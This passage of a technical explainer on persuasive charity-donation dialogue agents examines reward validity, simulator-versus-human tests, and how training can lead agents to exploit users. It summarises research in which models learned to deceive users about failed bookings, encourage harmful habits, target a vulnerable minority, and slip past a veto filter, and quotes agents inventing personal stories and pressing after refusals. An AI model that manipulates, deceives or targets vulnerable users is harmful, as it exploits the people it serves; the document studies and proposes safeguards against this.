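Testing in this order saves money and spares users. If the reward is unrelated to donations, there is no point in running the simulator. Before any users talk to the agent, the simulator can reveal that it never asks for money.

### The reward against real outcomes

For the first test, the designer sets aside recorded conversations with known donations, computes the reward for each, and measures how well it predicts what the user gave. The usual measure is R²:

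R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

Suppose four users gave $0, $0, $1 and $1, and a predictor estimated $0.40, $0.40, $0.60 and $0.60. Its squared errors add up to 0.64. Guessing the average of $0.50 for everyone would give a total of 1.00, so R² is 1 − 0.64/1.00 = 0.36.

*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* reports this check for the three predictors that make up its reward. The typical error below is the root mean squared error, and the last column is derived from the other two.

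| Predictor | R² | Typical error | Typical error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.015 | 0.776 | 0.782 |
| Donation | 0.155 | 0.440 | 0.479 |
| Change of mind | 0.063 | 0.741 | 0.766 |

The donation predictor is the best of the three. It does about 8% better than guessing the average, while the agreement predictor does less than 1% better.

A reward with a low R² can still be useful for comparing two policies. The comparison doesn't require accurate predictions of what each user will give, because random errors shrink when averaged. The researchers ran 240 conversations per policy. If the donation predictor's errors were independent and averaged zero, its average over 240 conversations would typically be off by only 0.44 / √240, or about 0.03. However, averaging doesn't remove errors that are consistently in the same direction.

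Training makes that kind of error more likely, and here the evaluation can't detect it. The personality-aware system learned from the three predictors, and the researchers compared policies by adding up the same predictors' scores. Suppose the donation predictor adds $0.10 whenever the user says something warm, although warm users give no more than others. One policy draws warm remarks in 30% of conversations, and another has learned to draw them in 80%. If users give both policies $0.35 on average, the predicted averages will be $0.38 for the first and $0.43 for the second. The second policy appears to raise more money because it has learned to draw remarks that the predictor overvalues.

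In the study's main findings, policies that included an estimate of the user's personality mostly earned higher total rewards, but those totals are predictions about simulated donors. The comparison of agreement scores is even weaker evidence, because the agreement predictor has not been shown to predict agreement. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on predicted rewards instead of feedback from people.

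A designer could make the evaluation partly independent of the training reward by splitting the human conversations in half, building one predictor from each, and using one for training and the other for evaluation. This would expose quirks that come from one half of the data, but not an error that both predictors share, such as mistaking warmth for generosity.

A designer who sets points by hand also needs to check them against donations. Shi and colleagues gave every human reply the same 10 points, so the designer would have to rescore those replies as if the model had written them, and then compare each dialogue's total with its donation.

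### From simulated users to people

Hiraoka and colleagues compared three policies for their camera-selling agent: one that picked acts at random, one trained without framing, and one trained with all 13 acts, including framing. Each policy held 1,000 simulated conversations. Both trained policies earned more reward than the random one, mainly through higher satisfaction, but only the policy with framing sold camera A more often.

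They then recruited 13 people to play customers. Each person had one conversation with each policy and one in which the study's first author chose the acts. In this setup, called a Wizard of Oz experiment, a human operator sat behind a partition, listened to the customer, and entered the matching dialogue act. The policy chose the reply act, and a program found six suitable sentences. The operator picked one, corrected it if necessary, and had a synthetic voice read it out.

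When tested with people, the policy without framing did no better than choosing at random, and it was much less successful at selling camera A than in simulation. The policy with framing kept its advantage and earned about as much reward as the human choosing the acts.

Besides overestimating satisfaction, the simulator underestimated sales, especially for the policy with framing. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total reward. If simulated satisfaction is 0.8 and success 0.4, while the real figures are 0.6 and 0.6, the total reward is the same. A designer who compared only the totals would conclude that the simulator was accurate.

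This experiment tested the choice of dialogue acts more than a complete agent, because a person listened to the participants and could correct the agent's wording. It was also so small that one participant changing their mind would move a policy's success rate by almost 8 percentage points. Participants only said which camera they would want and did not buy one.

Hong and colleagues used real money. They asked 15 people to talk to each of several charity agents three times, in random order. Participants could donate up to $2 and keep the rest. The researchers also ran 400 conversations per agent with GPT-3.5 playing the user as philanthropic, caring, unfriendly or sceptical. The average donations were:

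| Agent | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Offline Q-learning on rewritten conversations | $0.57 | $0.85 |
| Offline Q-learning on conversations written from scratch | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted to choose from a list of strategies | $0.51 | $0.40 |
| GPT-3.5, planning ahead before each reply | $0.42 | $0.35 |
| Imitation of the best rewritten conversations | $0.35 | $0.51 |
| Imitation of the best human conversations | $0.31 | $0.42 |

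Hong and colleagues' proposed agent, in the first row, has the highest average in both columns. It leads the prompted GPT-3.5 in the third row by $0.45 in simulation but by only $0.06 with people.

Whether $0.06 means anything depends on the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate. For the difference between two averages, it is the square root of the sum of each variance divided by its number of conversations. Donations had a standard deviation of $0.75 for the proposed agent and $0.40 for the prompted one. With 45 conversations each, treated as independent, the standard error is

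√(0.75² / 45 + 0.40² / 45) = 0.13

The lead is therefore half a standard error, which chance alone could easily produce. The number of conversations is also uncertain, because Hong and colleagues report a total of nine per person, which fits three agents, but the table has six.

The simulated lead is about 26 standard errors, so it isn't due to chance. But simulating more conversations only gives a more precise estimate of how the agents do when GPT-3.5 plays the donor. The simulation also ranked some agents wrongly, if the averages from people are right. It put the prompted GPT-3.5 fifth, behind both imitation agents, but with people it came third, ahead of both. Hong and colleagues attribute their agent's larger lead in simulation to the simulated users, half of whom were unfriendly or sceptical. That may be true, in which case the result depends on what share of real users are like that.

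### When the ranking reverses

Zhang and colleagues compared the wildfire agent *DiPS* with a language model given no examples and with one that retrieved examples from all the earlier conversations without choosing a persona. *DiPS* came last with simulated residents but first with people.

| Method | Simulated residents who agreed to leave | People who agreed to leave |
|---|---|---|
| *DiPS* | 63% | 79% |
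| No examples | 81% | 74% |
| Retrieved examples | 78% | 68% |

The researchers might have dropped the method if they had stopped after simulation, but the results with people don't establish that it is better. The percentages give each resident equal weight, so two conversations with one resident count as much as fifteen with another. Without this weighting, *DiPS* persuaded people in 44 of 54 conversations and the model without examples in 42 of 54.

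In Zhang and colleagues' rebuilt simulator, *DiPS* succeeded in 92% of conversations, against 88% without examples and 78% with retrieved examples, the same order as with people. This match is weaker evidence for the simulator than it looks, because the researchers already knew the results with people when they revised it. They also gave *DiPS* fuller descriptions of residents' concerns, so the improvement could come from either those descriptions or the revised simulator. A fairer test would be to use the new simulator to predict the ranking of new methods before people try them. Zhang and colleagues plan to test the latest versions with people.

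Human operators in the earlier study persuaded 89% of residents, compared with 72% for the automated operators across all three methods. Most of the gap came from two characters. Ross, the stranded van driver, agreed in 93% of conversations with human operators but only 50% with automated ones, which often failed to commit clearly to sending help. Success also fell to between 47% and 60% when participants departed from the expected script by making new demands, a drop that won't appear in tests with a simulator that follows the script.

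The comparison is imperfect because the new participants typed whatever they liked, while the residents in the earlier study had only recorded lines.

### Ratings in place of decisions

Some tests replace the user's decision with a judgment by someone else. Kirti and colleagues had annotators with experience of insurance conversations rate replies from about 30% of their test set. For the small Llama model, the average rating for persuasive effectiveness rose from 2.46 out of 5 after imitation training to 4.36 with *PersuaRL*, and the rating for handling resistance rose from 3.38 to 4.46.

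To address the worry about circularity, Kirti and colleagues argue that the agent has little opportunity to find phrases the judge happens to score highly, because the reward affects the writing model only through the choice of helpers. This is a good reason to expect less reward hacking than in a system that trains its wording directly on the score. But neither this argument nor the ratings show that a customer would buy. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test the agent in live conversations or measure what real users did.

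The automatic measures rank the models differently. BLEU, which measures how closely a reply's words and phrases match the recorded reply, was 0.398 for *PersuaRL* with the small Llama model and 0.036 for the much larger GPT-5. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored only 0.069, yet the language-model judge gave it 4.25 out of 5, more than any version of *PersuaRL*. BLEU favours models trained on this dataset because they learn to sound like it.

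Judges can also disagree about the outcome itself. In the first *DiPS* simulation, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each resident had agreed to leave. It counted 56% of the conversations as successes, while human annotators counted 68%, often because the model treated a conditional agreement as a "maybe". The model and the annotators gave the same verdict in 72% of conversations, which rose to about 90% after the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. GPT-4o-mini also played the residents and wrote the operator's messages in this simulation, so its quirks could affect three parts of the test.

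Even users' own ratings of persuasiveness can fail to match their behavior. Shi and colleagues include a conversation in which the user rated the agent 5 out of 5 for persuasiveness but donated nothing. Another user rated it 3 and donated 50 cents. A test based only on ratings would have ranked these two conversations in the wrong order.

### Removing parts of the reward

An agent may persuade people for reasons unrelated to its reward, such as a better language model. To find out what the reward contributes, a designer needs to compare two versions of the agent that differ only in the reward.

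Shi and colleagues came close to this test by comparing their charity agent with and without the reinforcement-learning step. Both versions kept the filter that removes repetitive or inconsistent replies and the response imitator that picks among the rest. About 50 people talked to each version and then privately entered how much of their pay to donate.

| Measure | With reinforcement learning | Without |
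|---|---|---|
| Candidate replies containing a strategy | 51.2% | 49.6% |
| Rated persuasiveness, out of 5 | 2.98 | 2.72 |
| Rated consistency, out of 5 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Rated lack of repetition, out of 5 | 3.50 | 3.78 |
| Overall experience, out of 5 | 4.00 | 4.11 |
| Average donation | $0.53 | $0.62 |
| Share who donated | 61% | 72% |

Training made persuasive strategies slightly more common, which was one aim of the reward. Users also rated the agent as more persuasive, but fewer of them donated, and they gave less on average.

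This looks like a clear case of a reward improving the wrong thing, but the study is too small to show it. For the difference between two shares, p and q, with n people in each group, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n + q(1 − q) / n)

With p = 0.61, q = 0.72 and n = 50, the standard error is √(0.2379 / 50 + 0.2016 / 50) = 0.094, or about 9 percentage points. (No whole number of donors out of 50 gives 61%, so the groups may not have been exactly that size, but a difference of one person hardly changes the result.) An approximate 95% confidence interval extends two standard errors either side of the 11-point gap. The training could have had any effect from cutting the share of donors by about 30 points to raising it by about 8, so the data show neither a benefit nor a harm.

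The same caution applies to the higher persuasiveness rating. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the standard error of the difference would be 0.24, close to the observed gap of 0.26. Shi and colleagues report statistically significant results, but they compared each version with an older system, not the two versions with each other. Compared with that system, the version without reinforcement learning had significantly higher donations and a significantly larger share of donors. The version with reinforcement learning improved significantly on rated persuasiveness and the average donation.

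A designer would need about 285 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 11 points at the usual 5% significance level, and roughly 1,450 per version for a true difference of 5 points. Paying participants $2 each to test two versions would cost about $1,140 for the 11-point difference and $5,800 for the 5-point difference.

Removing the whole training step also can't show which part of the reward mattered. To test the strategy bonus, a designer would retrain with 2 points for every acceptable reply, whether or not it contained a strategy, and change nothing else. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* removes a single term, the penalty for changing one's mind, but it measures the effect on changes of mind with the same predictor that supplied the penalty, and that predictor had an R² of 0.063.

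The later *DiPS* simulation compared a learned policy with other ways of choosing a persona. When the system picked a persona at random on each turn instead of using the learned values, success fell from 92% to between 69% and 78%, depending on the version. With a persona deliberately mismatched to the resident, it fell to 51%. The choice of persona therefore affects success in this simulator, but the same comparison with people is still missing.

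Removing a component can also lower a system's score for reasons that have little to do with the component's value. When Kirti and colleagues removed the helper that suggests a persuasion strategy, BLEU for one small model fell from 0.375 to 0.284. The same model with imitation training and no helpers had scored 0.305. Three helpers are unlikely to be worse than none, so part of the drop may come from disrupting a system built around four. The designer should retrain fully after each removal and include the simplest version in the comparison.

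### What the test should record

These studies differ most in what the person on the other side had at stake.

| Study | Who responded | What the researchers measured | Real decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* | Simulated donors | Predicted rewards | No |
| Hiraoka and colleagues | 13 people playing customers | Satisfaction and stated choice of camera | No |
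| Kirti and colleagues | Annotators reading replies | Ratings | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | People playing residents | Whether they felt convinced to leave | No |
| Shi and colleagues | About 50 people per version | Donations from their pay | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues | 15 people | Donations from money they could keep | Yes |

A sufficient test of the charity agent would build on the last two designs, with several hundred people in each group. It would assign each person at random to one version of the agent, so that donating to one version couldn't affect what they gave to the next. One group would get a single plain request, because some people donate without any persuasion. If 50% give after a plain request and 55% after ten turns of appeals, the appeals added only 5 percentage points.

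For every conversation, the designer would record each term of the reward, the donation promised, the amount actually given, and any attempt to refuse or leave. The designer could then check whether conversations and versions of the agent with higher rewards also raised more money from people. The designer would separately ask users what they believed about the charity and the agent when they decided, because donation records don't show whether someone gave under a false belief.

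The donation also needs a follow-up, because Shi and colleagues recorded it straight after the conversation, when the agent's appeals were still fresh. A week later, a designer could offer donors their money back and ask everyone whether they would make the same choice again, including people who refused, since some of them may wish they had given. Both the refund and the question are necessary, because many people won't fill in a form to recover 50 cents. The designer should also report how many people in each group didn't reply, as those who felt pressured may be the least willing to hear from the researchers.

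Suppose 300 people talk to each of two versions, and all of them answer the follow-up:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Donated | 210 (70%) | 180 (60%) |
| Took the money back | 45 | 6 |
| Left the donation but regretted it | 27 | 9 |
| Donated and stood by it | 138 (46%) | 165 (55%) |

Version A has 30 more donors on the day of the conversation, but a week later version B has 27 more donors who are still content with their decision. The change-of-mind penalty in the personality-aware reward wouldn't reflect this difference, because it compares what users say in the conversation with what they give at the end of it, and all 45 people who later took their money back had given at that point.

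## How the trained agent can come to exploit the user

In the invented follow-up at the end of the last section, 45 people took back the money they had given to version A. Some may have changed their minds. Others may have given because the agent told them something false, or because they couldn't find a polite way to end the conversation. The donation records look the same in each case, so judging the agent requires a standard for how it got the money.

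### Persuasion, manipulation and exploitation

Persuasion, the broadest term, covers any attempt, honest or not, to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is harder to define. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes it along four axes: incentives (whether the system gains from influencing people), intent (whether it aims to influence them), covertness (whether the influence is hidden) and harm. Incentives don't distinguish a good charity agent from a bad one, because any agent rewarded for donations has an incentive to influence its users.

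Intent is difficult to establish in a program. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, discuss a test under which a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. The planner described in the section on training, which simulates whole conversations before each reply, would probably meet this test, but a policy that looks up the act with the highest Q-value probably wouldn't, even if both agents pressed the same user in the same words. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intent from other evidence, such as the designers' aims, the product's purpose, or the effects that someone could have foreseen, as in negligence law. By that last standard, a designer who rewards only donations is responsible for pressure on users, because that pressure is easy to foresee.

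Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. According to Franklin and colleagues, the most influential view treats manipulation as hidden influence, but guilt trips don't fit it well. People often know that someone is trying to make them feel guilty, but give in anyway. A designer who looked only for hidden influence would therefore miss an agent that uses guilt openly.

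Exploitation of the user is narrower than manipulation. It means gaining the persuasive goal through a user's weakness, false belief or inability to refuse, against that user's interests. Both parts of the definition have to hold, as these invented cases show:

| Why the user gave $1 | Effect on the user | Exploitation? |
|---|---|---|
| True facts about the charity | Glad to have given | No |
| Had already decided to give, then heard an invented story | Glad to have given | No, although the agent lied |
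| Too anxious to refuse a fourth request | Needed the dollar for food | Yes |
| Believed a false promise to match the gift | Can easily afford it | Disputed |

Whether the last case is exploitation depends on what counts as a person's interests. The user lost little money but also lost the chance to decide based on true information, and people who value that chance will call this exploitation. Some would widen the definition further to include deals that leave a person better off than no deal at all. For example, many people would say that a tow company exploits a stranded driver by charging ten times the usual price.

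A designer can apply the definition to each donation by asking whether the user would have given without the weakness, the false belief or the difficulty of refusing, and whether giving left the user worse off by their own standards. The designer can seldom be certain of either answer from the transcript.

### The user as part of the environment

In the decision process from the first section, the user appears only in the transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), as the floor would for a robot learning to walk. The charity agent learns which acts make users donate, just as the robot learns where the floor gives it a good grip.

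Suppose two acts each raise the chance of a $1 donation from 40% to 50%. One answers the user's question about how the charity spends its money. The other repeats the request until refusing feels awkward. If the donation follows immediately and is the only reward, both acts have a Q-value of 0.50, and Q-learning reinforces them equally because the update doesn't take into account why the user donated. Training can therefore teach the agent to exploit any weakness in the user that makes a donation more likely, even though nobody programmed it to look for weaknesses.

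Carroll and colleagues point out that this incentive depends on how much power the system has over people. It exists only if the system can influence them, and it often exists when doing so is easy. For the charity agent, making another appeal takes at most one turn.

Current language models have a good deal of this power. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. They attribute the AI's advantage in their political experiments to how much information it could quickly supply. When they limited it to the message length and speed of human debaters, it did no better than coached debaters. An agent can thus be very persuasive without relying on anyone's weakness, but a reward based on donations is no higher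 for facts than for pressure when both work equally well.

### Pressing only the users who give way

Many people dislike pressure, so an agent that presses everyone may raise less money. An agent that can tell users apart has a better option. Suppose pressure brings in $1.80 more from 2% of users and $0.05 less from each of the rest. Averaged over all users, the results are:

| Policy | Gain from the 2% | Loss from the 98% | Change per user |
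|---|---|---|---|
| Press everyone | 0.02 × $1.80 = 3.6 cents | 0.98 × $0.05 = 4.9 cents | −1.3 cents |
| Press only the 2% | 3.6 cents | 0 | +3.6 cents |

An agent that treats all users alike will learn not to press them, but one that can recognise the 2% will learn to press those users. This raises the mean donation by about a tenth of the $0.35 mean from the human conversations. Donations can't exceed $2, so users who give an extra $1.80 would otherwise have given at most 20 cents and now give nearly all their pay.

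The agent doesn't need to recognise them reliably. If p is the chance that a particular user is one of the 2%, pressing that user pays when

1.80p > 0.05(1 − p)

which means when p is above 2.7%. An estimate that moves the chance from 2% to 3% is enough. Suppose the agent's estimate flags 80% of the vulnerable users and, by mistake, 20% of the others. Pressing everyone it flags still gains 0.8 × 3.6 − 0.2 × 4.9 = 1.9 cents per user. The agent then presses about 21% of all users, and more than nine in ten of those it presses are not among the vulnerable.

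The more accurately the agent targets users who are susceptible to pressure, the harder the exploitation is to notice. If the agent pressures only the 2% of users who will give in, the average donation goes up, and a designer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of the pressure.

The policy in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* has an estimate of the user's personality in its state, which is the kind of input that targeting requires. The estimates share some structure with people's real survey answers but leave much of the variation unexplained. As the calculation shows, weak estimates can be enough for targeting if the traits are related to how people respond to pressure.

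Nobody has shown that this policy pressures vulnerable people. Its higher rewards in simulation could come from something harmless, such as giving more facts to people who like them. The researchers argue that their system avoids manipulation because it infers personality from the dialogue instead of relying on fixed stereotypes. That makes the personality estimate fairer, but the reward still determines how the policy uses it.

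Targeting may not make an agent much more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had language models argue about political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Giving the models information about the person, such as their initial opinion and demographics, added only 0.43 percentage points to the average change in opinion. No method of personalisation added more than one point in any of the paper's studies.

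A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. In the example above, targeting adds 3.6 cents per user on average but takes $1.80 from each person it affects. The study was about opinions instead of money and didn't look for a few people who were strongly affected, so it neither confirms nor rules out this pattern.

### Conversations with the charity agents

Shi and colleagues print several conversations between paid participants and versions of their charity agent. In one, the fully trained agent says it donates to Save the Children, and the user soon offers $1, half of their pay. The agent mentions having a daughter and knowing what it is like to go to bed hungry only after this offer.

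All three claims are false, but only the agent's claim to be a donor came early enough to influence the pledge. The agent mentioned the daughter and the hunger after the user had pledged. Those claims may still have helped persuade the user to follow through, because the user entered the actual amount privately after the conversation and, before leaving, had agreed that nobody deserves to go to bed hungry.

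The earlier example of the user who had just started working also comes from the trained agent, and the full conversation is more troubling. After the agent gives more information about the charity, the user promises to follow up later, "Because i feel so bad that i cant give back right now". The agent replies that people are under a lot of pressure to give, and that many feel they are not good enough or worthy. The user says they have been feeling this way lately. After the agent says that even a small donation can help, the user offers the 50 cents.

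This could be exploitation by the definition above, because the user had said they were short of money and felt guilty, and the agent's next messages focused on the guilt. But the user also wanted to help, gave a quarter of the $2 payment, rated the conversation 5 out of 5 on every question, and praised the agent for being patient. The high rating doesn't rule out exploitation, since someone who has just given money to stop feeling guilty may feel relieved and grateful. Only the user could say whether, a week later, they were glad they had given.

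The third user was a single mother with a toddler. She asked how she could know the charity was real, said she would give nothing if she had to decide right then, and told the agent it would have to be more convincing. When she said the money would come from her son, the agent replied that helping a child was more important than helping oneself. She answered that her own child came first. The agent then asked how much she would like to donate, "just to confirm", and she gave 50 cents because the agent was "so consistent".

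She was talking to the version without reinforcement learning, so training on the reward can't explain the pressure. The underlying language model had learned from human persuaders, who may also have kept going after a refusal. A donation-based reward would permit such pressure, since it would still count her gift as a success, but the printed conversations don't show that the reward caused any.

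Persistence didn't work on everyone. An older model without any of Shi and colleagues' additions asked one user four times about donating, although the user had explained that they gave to other charities. The user donated nothing and rated the agent's persuasiveness 1 out of 5. An agent that learned to distinguish this user from the single mother would have learned which users to pressure.

### Learning to target users for approval

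The best experimental evidence that training can produce targeting comes from agents trained to get approval instead of money. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get good ratings from simulated users. Its developer had already trained it to behave safely. The model wrote whole replies instead of choosing from a list of dialogue acts.

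In each round of training, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model, playing the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as having a thumbs-down. They then trained the model to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

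The researchers built four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations between them. Conversations lasted one or two turns.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Say that the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
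| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | A user asks about a political issue | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had shown little of it except in the advice setting. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asks whether it is all right to sell medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model praises the plan and suggests how to keep anyone from noticing. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

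In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people would prefer honest advice. So in that setting they made only some users "gameable", meaning that they gave high ratings to replies that supported their habit. The model could see a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

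The word "gullible" may have been an unusually strong hint, so the researchers tried other clues with an even mix of the two groups. When the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model learned to target users who liked red. When the two groups had identical openings, the model could tell them apart only by their responses during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. The researchers expect these shares to depend on how common gameable users are, for the same reason that the charity agent's decision to press depends on p.

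This last experiment matters for agents that have no personality estimate. A charity agent could ask an early question and decide whether to press for a donation based on whether the user apologises for hesitating.

#### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues tested two kinds of countermeasure. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into every round, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A developer who relied on those tests might have thought the model was safe.

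The second countermeasure used GPT-4o-mini as a "veto" model to remove training conversations it flagged as harmful. The researchers tried versions of the veto based on a simple instruction, a longer set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. These filters often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

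In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This also avoided the bad rating that came with admitting an error, and the veto model was less likely to catch it. In the therapy-talk and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

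The standard tests were poor at detecting the problem even without extra safety training. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. A test that rarely includes vulnerable users provides little evidence of how the model treats them.

The researchers also asked the trained model to reason in private before replying. In this reasoning, the model usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when that required misreading the user's situation. This complicates the test of intent, because a designer who looked for an explicit plan to cause harm would rarely find one. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its reply.

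#### What simulated users can show

The users in these conversations were simulated. The researchers programmed some of them to reward harmful replies, and the agent learned this during training. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an agent can learn to find a vulnerable minority if one exists, but it doesn't show how many real people would reward such replies.

Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always fails, and people who take the harmful action in the advice setting have a good experience. They argue that a small share of vulnerable users is enough for the result to matter, and that running the experiment on real people would be expensive and raise ethical problems. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, about as long as the charity conversations, but training became unstable and didn't produce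 noticeably more harm than with one or two steps. Better training methods might change that, but the targeting they observed came from very short conversations.

### The cost to truthfulness

An agent can also get a donation by making the user believe something false, so it matters whether optimising for persuasion makes an agent less truthful. Political experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this on real people. They trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. On each turn, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With two open Llama models, this method made conversations 2.32 percentage points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

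Selecting among finished replies is gentler than training on the score, but here it still made the conversations less accurate.

The models don't seem to have persuaded people by being inaccurate. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use invented information, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. Still, the most persuasive combinations of model and method made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with overall averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Multiplying these figures gives about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9, so the user hears far more falsehoods even if they don't make the agent more persuasive.

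By contrast, training the same Llama models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points and left persuasiveness about the same. Whether training makes a model less accurate therefore depends on what the designer optimises and how.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers each chose one. The model then learned to write pitches like the one most customers chose. In one version of the training, it also learned to predict the customers' reasons.

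With the second version, the share of the Llama model's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. El and Zou report this as a 14% increase, which is a relative figure equal to about three more pitches per thousand. In one example, the trained model describes a watch case as silicone, although the product description doesn't mention that material. Real people preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Misrepresentation was too rare to account for most of that preference, so the model must mainly have learned legitimate ways to sell.

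Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its original, so the results are less uniform than the paper's title suggests. In the other two, training reduced the Llama model's disinformation on social media, from 7.78% to 5.53% in one case. As with the political conversations, dishonesty can also increase without contributing much to success. In the sales task, the other model, Qwen, misrepresented products more often after training but was hardly more successful at selling them.

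In bargaining, an agent can benefit from creating a false impression. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) to divide a set of objects that were worth different amounts to each side. Without being programmed to bluff, some agents learned to show interest in an object that was worth nothing to them so that they could later give it up as if it were a concession.

A charity agent could benefit from falsehoods in the same way, and the one that claimed to have given $1 may have benefited from that claim. Even falsehoods that don't raise donations may become more common along with the true claims that do.

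### Consent, good causes and a short list of acts

Researchers who build charity agents can answer some of these concerns. Their participants agreed to a paid task and could privately enter $0, whatever they had said in the conversation. Many people use that freedom, as the broken promises in Wang and colleagues' conversations show. Someone who feels unable to refuse can therefore say yes and keep the money, which makes the charity task much safer than a sales call in which agreement is binding.

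However, people can consent only to what they know about. Shi and colleagues told users at the end of the conversation that they had been talking to a chatbot. Until then, if the agent said it had a daughter or had donated, users had little reason to think this impossible. People who agree to discuss a charity also have not necessarily agreed to let a program estimate their personality and choose its appeals accordingly.

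The participants in Shi and colleagues' study gave $98.76 to Save the Children, which may seem to justify a few minutes of mild pressure. This is a reasonable defence of asking twice but a weaker one of targeting, because the extra 3.6 cents per user comes entirely from people who donate almost everything they earned. The reward also includes the amount of the donation but nothing about the charity's work, so the same policy would serve a fraudulent charity equally well.

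Agents built on dialogue acts can't do very much, which limits how they can exploit a user. The personality-aware system chooses among 27 acts and usually takes its sentences from recorded human conversations. A language model writes a reply only when no recorded sentence fits well. The system is unlikely to invent an elaborate lie, and it has no act for encouraging someone to steal medication.

A short list of dialogue acts limits what the agent can say more than it limits which users the agent presses. Targeting users requires only one ordinary act, the proposition of donation, and a state that helps the policy predict who will give in when asked again.

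## Limiting exploitation through the reward, the action set and oversight

A designer can protect users by changing the reward, by limiting which acts the agent may choose, or by adding checks that the agent can't influence. The conversations in the previous section raise three concerns that no single safeguard covers. One user gave after saying she would give nothing, one gave after the agent claimed to be a donor, and one was short of money and felt guilty.

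| Safeguard | Pressed after a refusal | Told that the agent donates | Short of money and feeling guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction in the reward | Only if the user gives a bad rating | No | No, this user gave top ratings |
| Regret in the reward | If the user answers a follow-up | Only if the user learns the truth | If the user answers a follow-up |
| Stopping at a refusal | If the system recognises the refusal | No | Only if "can't right now" counts as a refusal |
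| Vetted sentences | No | Yes | If the reviewer removes guilt appeals |
| Saying that the agent is a machine | May make refusing easier | Makes the claim harder to believe | Little |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Unlikely at $2 | Unlikely at $2 | Unlikely at $2 |

### Rewarding what is good for the user

User satisfaction is the easiest user-side reward term to collect, but it protects users the least. Williams and colleagues trained a model on users' approval, and it learned to exploit them as a result.

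Regret is closer to what matters. In the invented follow-up with 300 users per version, version A had 210 donors, 72 of whom took their money back or regretted giving. Version B had 180 donors and 15 such cases. If each donation earns 1 point and each such case subtracts k points, the totals are 210 − 72k and 180 − 15k. Version B scores higher when k is above 30/57, or about 0.53.

Users' answers for the regret term arrive a week late and some never arrive, so a designer would probably train a program to predict regret from the conversation. The agent could then exploit that program's errors. Users who never find out that a story was false also have no reason to regret believing it, so the designer should use the follow-up to correct any false claims before asking about regret.

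A designer can also reward only informed donations. Before giving, the user answers three questions on a separate screen: whether they were talking to a person or a program, where the money comes from, and whether they are free to give nothing. The agent earns a point for the donation only if all three answers are right. Suppose a deceptive policy gets donations from 50% of users, and 60% of those donors answer correctly, while an honest policy gets donations from 40% of users, and 90% of those donors answer correctly. The honest policy then earns 0.36 points per user, compared with 0.30 for the deceptive one. But the single mother might have passed this test, because a person can know all the facts and still find it hard to keep saying no.

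### The change-of-mind penalty

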